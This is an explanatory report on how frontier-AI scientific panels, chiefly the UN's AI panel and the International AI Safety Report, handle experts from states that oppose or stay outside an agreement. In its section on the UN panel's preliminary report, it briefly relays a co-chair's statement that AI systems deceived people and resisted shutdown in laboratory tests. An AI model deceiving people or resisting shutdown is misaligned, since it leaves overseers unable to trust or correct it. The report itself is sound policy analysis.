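# Scientific advisory panels on frontier AI risk and experts from states outside the agreement

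## Parties, non-parties and who may sit on a scientific panel

A scientific advisory panel is a group of experts who assess evidence for the governments or officials making decisions on a subject. Many international agreements rely on one. Climate negotiators draw on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the International Whaling Commission has its own scientific committee. Since 2023 governments have set up comparable panels for artificial intelligence, and they have faced a question that also arose under older agreements, which is whether an expert may sit on the panel if her own state stayed out of the agreement, opposed it or left it.

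The question is hard for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because so few states build these systems. American developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to the Stanford AI Index figures in Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in November 2026 that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to weaponise AI, as reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). A treaty on frontier AI could therefore enter into force without the United States, and many of the people best able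 to advise the treaty's parties would then be citizens of a state that had refused to join.

### States inside and outside an agreement

A panel may be set up under a treaty, a resolution, a regulation or a summit mandate. The word "instrument" covers all of these, but only a treaty has parties. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties between states, defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Austria, for example, is a party to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

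A signatory is a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that, where a treaty requires ratification, signature only expresses a willingness to continue the process. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have all signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, but by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited its instrument of ratification, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, so at that date it had signatories but no parties. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend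 to join.

A non-party state is one that has never joined a treaty or has left it, and so is not bound by it. Japan has been a non-party to the whaling convention since it withdrew in 2019. An objecting state still belongs to the parent organisation but opposes the panel or withdraws from its work. The United States is an objecting state in relation to the UN's AI panel because it remains a UN member but voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

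Non-party and objecting states have different claims on a panel. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent, so a non-party state owes a treaty's panel no data and has no claim to a seat. Article 36 lets the parties offer outside states a right, which could include the right to put forward candidates, and presumes that the outside state assents unless there is an indication otherwise. Excluding outsiders is thus a choice the parties make when they write the treaty, not a requirement of the general law of treaties. An objecting state needs no such offer, since it keeps whatever rights membership of the organisation gives it.

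### What "an American expert" can mean

Suppose that France has joined a treaty on frontier AI and the United States has not. An American citizen works at a laboratory in Paris. France nominates her to the treaty's panel, where she serves in a personal capacity, that is, as an individual expert and not as a representative of any government. Her nationality is American, her workplace and her nominating state are French, and she speaks for neither country. Whether she counts as an outsider depends on which of these facts the membership rule tests. ("Home state" here always means the state of an expert's nationality, so hers is the United States.)

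The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which founded the UN's AI panel, allows no more than two of the panel's 40 members to share a nationality or affiliation. It asks the Secretary-General to give due consideration to nominations from member states, and it requires all members to serve in their personal capacity.

An expert's citizenship cannot be inferred from the country of their employer. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that four of the UN panel's 40 members hold their main positions at large American technology companies. This does not establish how many of the four are American citizens. Similarly, the EU's AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford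 as its lead scientific adviser, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* (2026). His university is outside the EU, but he may still be a citizen of a member state.

A panel member who serves in a personal capacity commits only herself when she agrees with a finding. Only people with formal authority from a state, such as a foreign minister or a delegate with a document of full powers, can represent it in making a treaty, and she has no such authority. Serving in a personal capacity does not prove that she is independent, since she may still rely on her government for research money or on her employer for access to its models.

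### Four kinds of membership rule

Party-only rules are the strictest and admit only experts from states that the treaty binds. The committee that reviews chemicals under the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants has such a rule. The reasoning is that these states should control advice that may add to their obligations. The rule excludes the American expert in Paris if "from a party" refers to nationality, but France can send her if the phrase refers to the state that designates the expert.

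A second kind of panel admits anyone a party nominates, regardless of nationality. The nuclear ban treaty's scientific group works roughly like this. The American in Paris qualifies, but only because France was willing to use a nomination on a foreigner. A scientist whom no party nominates cannot serve.

Candidates for the UN's AI panel respond to an open call with published criteria. The Secretary-General then recommends a list of 40, and the General Assembly appoints them. The General Assembly did not require that a candidate's home state support the panel, so Americans may serve on the same terms as anyone else. No more than two members may share a nationality, which limits each country to 5% of the seats. The United States and China together can therefore supply at most a tenth of the members, a small share if most of the relevant knowledge is in those two countries. The panel also allows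 no more than two members with the same affiliation, but this limit seems to apply to each employer separately, which would allow four people from American technology companies to serve together as long as no company supplies more than two.

The last kind sets a fixed share for outsiders. The EU has a quota for third-country nationals, its term for citizens of states outside the Union, on the panel of 60 independent experts that advises on its AI Act. The panel's rule groups Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway with the member states. A share written as a percentage can be either a ceiling, which protects insiders from being outnumbered, or a floor, which guarantees outsiders some places.

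A seat is also only one way to take part in a panel. Full members help settle the findings, while observers attend and may usually speak but have no say in the findings. Authors draft the text, and peer reviewers comment on it, but the authors decide what to change. The IPCC's members are governments, which help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. An American scientist takes part as an author, whatever her government's standing. On the UN's AI panel, the scientists themselves are the members. The UN General Assembly also allows that panel to consult outside experts informally, so an expert excluded by the cap can still be heard, though she has no part in agreeing the report.

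### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

The most widely used account of what a panel can gain or lose by these rules comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues, in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) and a shorter paper, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They claim that scientific information is more likely to affect decisions when its producers raise its salience, credibility and legitimacy together. Salience is the information's relevance to the choices an audience faces, including whether it arrives in time. Credibility is the audience's perception that the information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy is its perception that the process was unbiased and fair, both politically and procedurally, which for a panel means accepting that it was fairly composed and run.

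All three are judgments that vary by audience. In an example from Cash and colleagues, state officials trust a geological survey because it employs the best geologists and uses peer review, while local landowners distrust it because they think its staff do not understand conditions on their land. Most people cannot check the science themselves, so they judge credibility by proxies such as who took part. Membership causes so much trouble because people also judge legitimacy partly by who took part.

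A serious failure in one quality can be enough to make a report ineffective. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions that held little interest for them. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries questioned the absence of scientists from their part of the world. Their complaint was about legitimacy, and better peer review would not have resolved it.

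Choosing members to strengthen one quality of a panel can weaken another. If organisers exclude sceptics and unconventional experts to protect the panel's credibility, those excluded can call the process unfair. If they include government nominees to make it fairer, the science may look tainted by politics. Widening the membership can also reduce legitimacy if some of the audience does not accept the new members. This risk matters most for experts from states outside the agreement. Parties that have accepted limits on their own AI developers may resent advice from a citizen of a state that refused any.

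Oweke describes a version of the trade-off in the negotiations over the UN panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative link to the panel and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. He negotiated for the developing countries, so this is one side's account, but the disagreement fits the framework well, because the developing countries were worried about legitimacy and the richer countries about credibility.

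These qualities can also rise together. Cash and colleagues give the example of adding scientists from developing countries to an assessment that northern scientists dominate. The new scientists make the assessment more credible by supplying missing knowledge, and more relevant by raising questions that matter to more governments. More countries also come to regard the result as their own.

The framework is useful for describing what went right or wrong with a panel, but it does not predict the effect of a given membership rule. The 2003 paper drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later article on eruption warnings. The 2002 paper reports on water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries. In at least the water and forecasting cases, most of the people involved wanted the information, unlike a government that opposes a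 panel's existence. Cash and colleagues also concede that they have found no formula for balancing the three qualities.

A panel can be credible and legitimate to most of its audience and still change nothing, so this report defines two further outcomes. Contestation is an open challenge by a state or group to a panel's existence, membership or findings. Influence is the observable use of a panel's findings in decisions by parties or others.

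### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that experts from outside states will bring knowledge to the panel and persuade people at home to listen to it. The water cases in Cash and colleagues give some support to the idea that outside experts bring needed knowledge. In southwest Nebraska, a local management district had worked with university researchers and federal scientists since the 1970s on models of the aquifer under the Great Plains. Several Texas districts without such close ties were ready to regulate pumping by the late 1990s, but they lacked the credible information they needed to persuade their constituents. A frontier AI treaty without access to American or Chinese expertise might face the same problem.

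In southern Africa, a forecasting institute based at Columbia University in New York struggled as a foreign institution and needed local institutions to give its forecasts legitimacy. Similarly, officials in Washington might take a panel's finding more seriously if American scientists had agreed to it. The analogy is loose, since African farmers had no political reason to reject a rainfall forecast.

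The opposing expectation is that experts from outside states bring conflicts of interest and cannot bind their governments. An AI expert from such a state may well work for a company that the treaty would restrain. Oweke doubts that the UN panel can keep its members free of industry influence, because four of them come from large American companies, and he notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. But this conflict comes from the job, so a citizen of a state party who works for the same company has it too. The UN General Assembly required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and did not mention nationality.

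The point about binding governments is harder to answer. If the panel's findings lead to new duties, only the parties bear them. The outside state's scientists will have helped shape rules that their own state can ignore, and that state may learn a good deal about the parties' thinking. It could then have less reason to join the agreement.

An expert from a state outside the agreement may improve a panel's report and also make it easier to attack. If outside experts mainly help, panels that exclude them should have visible gaps in their findings, and governments should use the work of panels on which their citizens sit. If outside experts mainly make reports easier to attack, disputes should focus on them, and their home governments should ignore the panel anyway. Membership may also matter little because governments decide on other grounds whether to listen.

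### Why the AI panels are only close analogues

As of November 2026 there is no global treaty on frontier AI, so no existing AI panel advises one. The UN's panel rests on a General Assembly resolution and the EU's on a regulation, while the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, has its mandate from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September 2026 (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Two months later, UN Secretary-General Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risks, which he wants by 2027 and with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, 2026, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) provide a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to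 Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but say that the political will to adopt it is lacking. The Council of Europe's convention, which was not in force in September, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The type of instrument affects what we can learn from each AI case. At the UN, an objecting state keeps its vote and can still nominate candidates, whereas a non-party to a treaty could do either only if the parties allowed it. The EU's regulation imposes duties on American companies that sell in the single market, although the United States had no vote on it. The summit mandate binds nobody. All three cases are good evidence of how experts and their home governments behave when the subject is AI. The treaties on nuclear weapons, chemicals and whaling are a better guide to what happens when some states have accepted obligations and others have refused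 them.

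## The UN scientific panel on AI and its American members

Two of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel are American, although the United States voted against appointing them. Of existing AI bodies, the panel is the closest to the situation a frontier AI treaty may one day be in, where scientists from an unwilling state help advise the other states. It published its first report only in July 2026, so there is much more evidence about how states reacted to its membership than about the effects of its findings.

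### The rules in resolution 79/325

The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. States had promised a panel a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and civil society discuss policy and the panel presents its report.

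The UN General Assembly gave the panel the narrow task of assessing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its members write one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. They may add briefs on particular themes, and their co-chairs answer questions from the Assembly up to twice a year. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can deal with military AI, such as autonomous weapons.

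An open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office. Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, according to IISD (2026), a think tank that follows UN negotiations. The Assembly appointed them eight days later for terms that end in February 2029.

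Guterres could choose no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, and he had to weigh expertise, range of disciplines, geography, gender and the technological level of the candidates' countries. UN employees could not serve. Individuals could apply without a nomination from their government. A government could not guarantee a citizen a place, and it could keep one off the panel only by persuading Guterres to drop the name or the Assembly to reject the list.

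Members must update the conflict-of-interest disclosures they made as candidates. The Assembly did not say what should happen once someone discloses a conflict. It set no rule for excluding a member from a discussion and no procedure for challenging an individual candidate, and both gaps mattered within months.

### What the negotiators fought over

The main dispute was over whether governments should have an administrative link to the panel, which developing countries wanted and richer countries opposed. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford white paper on the first draft of the resolution, went further and proposed a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of experts, to give the science some political backing.

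Oweke warns in a Council on Foreign Relations article that isolating a panel completely from governments can make its findings irrelevant to them. Close involvement has also caused problems in the IPCC, where governments have found it harder to approve the summaries as climate change has become more political. The final text is closer to what the richer countries wanted. Governments can nominate candidates for the UN panel and question its co-chairs, but they have no seat on it and do not approve its reports.

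Negotiators argued much less about technology companies. Industry pays for a large share of AI research, and all sides wanted to protect the panel from its influence. They also wanted some distance from the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and donors' money. According to Oweke, states were unwilling to hand the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on many agencies. That office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies. However, the United Nations states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews the findings.

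Negotiators could not agree on detailed working principles either, and Oweke says they settled for a vague resolution out of expediency. In the IPCC, a plenary of member governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The AI panel's members had to devise most of their own rules after starting work.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025 without asking for a vote. At the same meeting, however, the American representative demanded a recorded vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later, under the same president, the United States objected to the panel's establishment. The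 reported remarks of its diplomats do not explain the change.

In February the United States asked for a recorded vote on Guterres's list. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

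Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, as quoted in the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way".

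Her argument about the mandate is weak if it concerns only the panel, which cannot regulate anything or even make recommendations. It is stronger if she was thinking about what the panel could lead to. The panel reports to a Dialogue at which governments discuss policy, and an agreed account of the risks could make it easier to argue for common rules. When Guterres presented the panel's first report in July, he used it to urge governments not to wait before making such rules. A government that wants no global regulation of AI therefore has some reason to oppose the panel as an early step towards it.

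The worry about authoritarian influence fits less well with the panel's composition. The panel has two Chinese members, one Russian and one Iranian, who teaches at an American university, and no member has a veto under the working rules it later adopted. Lovelace had a stronger case on transparency. The UN published its selection criteria and named the bodies that reviewed the candidates, but its *FAQ* does not explain how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 applicants to 40.

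None of these objections concerned a particular person. Lovelace is not reported to have mentioned the two Americans on the list. At the start of the same meeting, the Assembly appointed another American, Paul Hanna, without a vote to the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that evaluates the UN's work. So the United States seems to have had no general objection to its citizens serving as independent experts at the UN.

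### Ukraine's objection to one member

Ukraine supported the panel and had joined a statement by the EU and others that welcomed it. Its delegate abstained because of the expert nominated by Russia, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics. The delegate said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, and called this a potential conflict of interest. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Neznamov as managing director for "human-centric AI" at Sberbank, a narrower job than managing the bank, and as chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

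Russia's war against Ukraine very likely played a part in the objection, but the stated ground was Neznamov's job, not his nationality, and that ground would also apply to experts from other countries. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. No delegation is reported to have objected to either of them. Disqualifying experts for government ties would exclude many people whom Ukraine's supporters would like to see on the panel. A test that counted only ties to hostile governments would be political and would not belong in a rule about conflicts of interest.

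The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, which Mexico's delegate said he regretted. Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov without also voting against the other 39 members, so it abstained, and Neznamov took his seat.

Ukraine and the United States both departed from a near-consensus in the vote, but their objections call for different remedies. Replacing Neznamov might have met Ukraine's concern, as might a rule keeping him out of discussions that touched on his employer or his government. The United States objected to having the panel at all, so no change of members would have satisfied it. Guterres had already given it as many seats as the Assembly allowed any country.

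### Two American citizens and eleven people at American institutions

Vipin Kumar is a professor of computer science at the University of Minnesota who works on AI for scientific discovery, especially in climate and environmental science. From 1998 to 2005 he ran a high-performance computing centre at the university for the US Army. Martha Palmer is a retired professor at the University of Colorado Boulder whose research is on how computers represent the meanings of words. Neither appears to work for a company that builds frontier AI.

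When the University of Minnesota (2026) announced Kumar's appointment four days after the vote, he said he looked forward to working with colleagues from around the world and hoped AI would serve "the broader global public good". He did not mention that his government had voted against the panel. Palmer seems to have made no public statement about the American position.

Nationality is a poor guide to how many panel members work for American institutions. Oweke counted four members at large American technology companies. They appear to be those at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, whom the UN lists as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian. The UN gives only one nationality for each member, so some of the four might also hold American citizenship, but none counted towards the limit of two Americans.

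The same is true of most members at American universities. The University of Minnesota counted nine members based at American institutions, but the universities it names account for eight. Adding the three company employees without an American university post to those eight gives at least eleven of the 40 members.

| Member | Nationality listed by the UN | American institution |
|---|---|---|
| Vipin Kumar | United States | University of Minnesota |
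| Martha Palmer | United States | University of Colorado Boulder (retired) |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Maria Ressa | Philippines | Columbia University |
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton University |
| Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | Princeton University |
| Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | Washington University in St. Louis |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce and Stanford University |
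| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft, in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind, in Paris |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta |

People who work at American institutions or have retired from them hold more than a quarter of the seats, while American citizens hold 5%. Dieng and Korolova bring Princeton to the limit of two members per affiliation, but another American university could still have supplied two more.

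Much of the UN panel's knowledge from American companies came through members who are not American citizens. Nickel, for example, leads research at Meta on the alignment and governance of frontier AI and is listed as German. A treaty body that excluded American citizens could recruit in the same way, which weakens the argument that a panel needs citizens of the leading AI states to have their knowledge. Such a body would also take on the companies' conflicts of interest, and Washington may still be able to put pressure on these members, since a foreign professor at an American university may depend on American research grants and sometimes an American visa.

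### The preliminary report

In March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as co-chairs. The panel then had less than four months before its report was due. It divided into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to human rights, and members ranked the groups they wanted to join. All members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. An editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group made urgent decisions.

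At a meeting in Madrid in April, the members discussed what they would do if one of them strongly rejected a conclusion. On 19 June, Bengio described their answer to the Assembly, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Each member would read the whole report at the end and decide whether to sign off. A member who disagreed could have this stated at the end of the report but could not stop publication. Kumar and Palmer therefore could not block findings that their government might dislike, and neither they nor any other member recorded a formal disagreement.

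The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Its central warning, as worded on the report's web page, is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". Ressa told reporters that the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written to be too hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. She also said that AI systems had deceived people and resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. The report's figures run only to May. Ressa described the report as the minimum that all the members could agree on.

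The finding most relevant to membership is that computing power is concentrated in two countries. The National reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries combined. Model development is less concentrated, but the United States leads there too. Ressa counted 35 notable models from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States. She said that 91% of notable models came from the private sector.

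The computing figures cover only the largest machines, not all the hardware that runs AI. A reporter at the launch cited them as showing that the United States and China control about 90% of global AI computing power, which goes further than the panel did. The two countries have 90% of the computing power in the largest machines but hold 10% of the panel's seats.

How much this imbalance weakens the panel depends on its task. At present the panel reviews published studies, which academics anywhere can do. They would have more trouble checking a company's claims about a model they cannot examine. According to the United Nations' published transcript of the launch, Ressa said that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world and that everyone else gets what the developers choose to share. More American seats would not solve this unless the new members could see the companies'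 data and were free to discuss it.

### Criticism of the report

Critics focused on the panel's independence and its account of AI, and said little about its American members. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, complained that the panel had published no declarations of its individual members' interests. The panel had named its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but had not said how much each gave or on what conditions. The researchers said this was not evidence of capture. They pointed out that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' disclosure forms, and asked the UN panel to publish its members' declarations too.

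They also criticised the panel for relying heavily on figures from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues thought that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members, and that without an account of how the panel ranked topics, readers could not tell whether this emphasis came from the evidence or the membership. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is hardly an opponent of the idea.

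*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". The 2019 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, referred to objectives set by humans. The panel's definition leaves humans out, which Salvaggio thinks draws attention away from the companies that design the systems. He attributes the omission partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk. This attribution is speculative, since 40 people agreed the text, but it is another example of a critic interpreting a finding based on who sat on the panel.

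Governments raised similar concerns. At the June meeting, the EU's delegate asked how the panel handled conflicts of interest when many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa replied that members update their disclosures continually, keep deliberations confidential and restrict access to meetings and documents. Pakistan and Uganda also asked for protection against commercial influence. Russia's delegate worried about the concentration of AI infrastructure in a small group of states, but he is not recorded as objecting to Americans helping to write the report.

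The opposing expectation in the previous section was that outside experts would make a panel easier to attack. Their nationality has not had that effect on the UN panel. Critics have attacked employers, funders and choice of topics, and have hardly mentioned the two American academics. A panel whose findings could restrict American companies would be a harder test, because critics might then look more closely at its American members.

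### Whether American membership changed anything

The United States knew that two Americans were on the list when it voted against the list, because Guterres had announced the names eight days earlier. Their inclusion did not win American support, though nobody can say what the United States would have done without them. It might have voted the same way and also complained about being excluded. Paraguay, which had no member on the list, also voted against it, and the reports of the meeting do not include its reasons.

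There is also little sign that having Americans on the panel softened the US position. The United States was not among the first 30 delegations to speak when the co-chairs met the Assembly in June. Several other governments used the meeting to highlight their own nationals on the panel. Poland's delegate was "happy and proud" that a Polish citizen was a member, the United Arab Emirates expressed pride in its member, and Brazil welcomed the appointment of Teresa Ludermir. Like Kumar and Palmer, these members serve in a personal capacity, but their governments clearly regard them as national assets.

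The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The summary by IISD (2026) describes the panel's presentation and Guterres's priorities of safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. It does not mention the United States, but it is too brief for that omission to show whether American officials attended or spoke.

American policy in other settings is a better guide to what influences the government, and it doesn't suggest that officials are waiting for advice from Kumar and Palmer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an American AI company, disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. The directive ended just before the panel published its report, so the report cannot have caused it. The directive shows that the American government was prepared to restrict frontier AI on its own authority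 while it rejected a role for the UN. President Trump has since dealt directly with China on human control of military systems, a subject the UN panel is not allowed to address.

The effect on press coverage was small and partly unwelcome. The Associated Press named the two Americans and the two Chinese members in its report of the vote. Euronews (2026) wrote that the United States still had "two representatives" on the panel despite its opposition, which is wrong because members serve in a personal capacity. The University of Minnesota made the same mistake in its announcement, calling Kumar "a U.S. representative". Such errors could become a real problem for a frontier AI treaty, since the press might tell citizens that their state was taking part when it had refused to join.

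By the launch in July, the American members no longer featured in coverage of the panel. Ten reporters questioned the co-chairs there, and none asked about the American vote or the two Americans. The National's article gave the American share of computing power but didn't mention that American scientists were among those who had agreed the report. If having American members was going to give the panel credibility in the United States, the launch was an obvious opportunity to mention them, but neither the reporters nor the co-chairs did.

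A remark at the same briefing suggests that a panel's membership can affect how people feel about it if the members are prominent enough. A Canadian broadcaster's reporter, whom Ressa introduced as both Filipino and Canadian, told the co-chairs, one Filipino and one Canadian, that she had never felt so represented by a panel. This was only one friendly remark at a press conference. But the co-chairs appear in public far more often than Kumar and Palmer, so an American co-chair would have been a much stronger test of whether compatriots make a panel more persuasive.

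Ressa gave a different reason why governments that disagree, such as those in Washington, Beijing and Manila, could all use the report. She said the panel describes the evidence and leaves states to decide what to do about it. Bengio agreed that recommendations would quickly politicise the work. The American vote is evidence that avoiding recommendations is not enough, since Washington objected to the panel even though it could not prescribe anything. Their absence may still make it easier for American officials to use the report quietly, without conceding that the UN should have commissioned it.

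### The 2027 review

The General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The resolution has no expiry date, but ending the mandate at the review could cut short the members' terms, which run until February 2029. By the time of the review, the panel should have published its first full annual report, which is due at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

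The United States has one vote in the Assembly and no veto, so it cannot end the panel if states vote roughly as they did in February 2026. To end it, the United States would have to persuade dozens of governments that have so far found the panel useful or harmless. Developing countries could reopen the argument about a link to governments at the same review, which seems at least as likely as American opposition to change the panel.

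A lack of money may be a greater danger to the panel than the vote, because a state that is outvoted can still decline to contribute and leave the panel's supporters to pay. The Assembly told the secretariat to work within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. In June, Bengio asked states to keep paying for meetings in person. On the day he introduced the panel's report, Guterres also complained that member states do not always pay their regular UN dues in full and on time.

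## The International AI Safety Report and its government nominees

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's panel, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an older assessment that began at a summit. The report is not based on a treaty, so it has no parties, and governments take part by nominating advisers. The United States did so for the first edition, published in January 2025, but is not listed among the nominating states for the second, published in February 2026. Scientists at American universities helped write both editions.

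### A summit mandate with a British secretariat

In November 2023 Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Thirty nations agreed there to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK government's web page about the first edition. Britain then commissioned Bengio to lead the work. Its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British government agreed to continue providing the secretariat until the participating countries settled on a long-term international home for it, and the same two institutes still ran it for the second edition.

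An interim edition by 75 experts came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition, by 96 experts, followed for the Paris summit of February 2025. AI was changing too fast for a yearly report to keep up, so Bengio's team added two short updates in autumn 2025. The second full edition, with more than 100 contributors, came out before a summit in Delhi. Like the UN panel, the Safety Report makes no policy recommendations.

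### Nominees comment and the chair decides

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on scope and wording. Each state invited to the Bletchley summit may nominate one person to a separate Expert Advisory Panel, and so may the UN, the EU and the OECD.

The nominees meet at least twice per edition and comment on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring them to agreement. If that fails, the chair decides, and nobody on the panel has a veto. A nominee who still objects to the near-final version may have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

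The British government wrote these rules for the first report and meant to revise them before later ones, but the balance of power seems to have stayed the same. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the writers had full discretion. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had a section headed "Differing views". Neither full edition lists such a section in its table of contents, though a nominee's dissent could also appear in a footnote.

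Nominees have closer ties to their governments than members of the UN panel do, who serve in a personal capacity. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls the nominees representatives, and many hold government posts. Its list includes officials from the US Commerce Department and the French government, but also a professor from São Paulo and a Sony executive whom Japan nominated.

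Under the rules, no government could insist on a change to the 2025 text. But officials commented on the drafts, and the rules had a secretariat inside a British government institute collate the comments and coordinate the edits. The UK government therefore goes too far in claiming that no government or industry had any influence over the text.

### The American nominee leaves and the Chinese one stays

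Twenty-nine states nominated advisers for both full editions. Nine are in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Ukraine) and nine in Asia and the Pacific (China, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand). The others are Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile in the Americas, Türkiye, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East, and Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria in Africa. The United States also nominated advisers in 2025 but not in 2026, and no other state replaced it. The change is easy to miss because the 2026 edition groups the 29 countries with three organisations as "over 30 countries and international organisations".

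| Stage | Nominating states | American nominee | Chinese nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim edition, May 2024 | 30 | Saif M. Khan, Commerce Department | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 30 | Saif M. Khan | Yi Zeng |
| Panel list for the second edition, July 2025 | 28, with Australia and the Philippines yet to name anyone | Abby Warren, Commerce Department | Yi Zeng |
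| Second full edition, February 2026 | 29 | None | China on the list, without a name |

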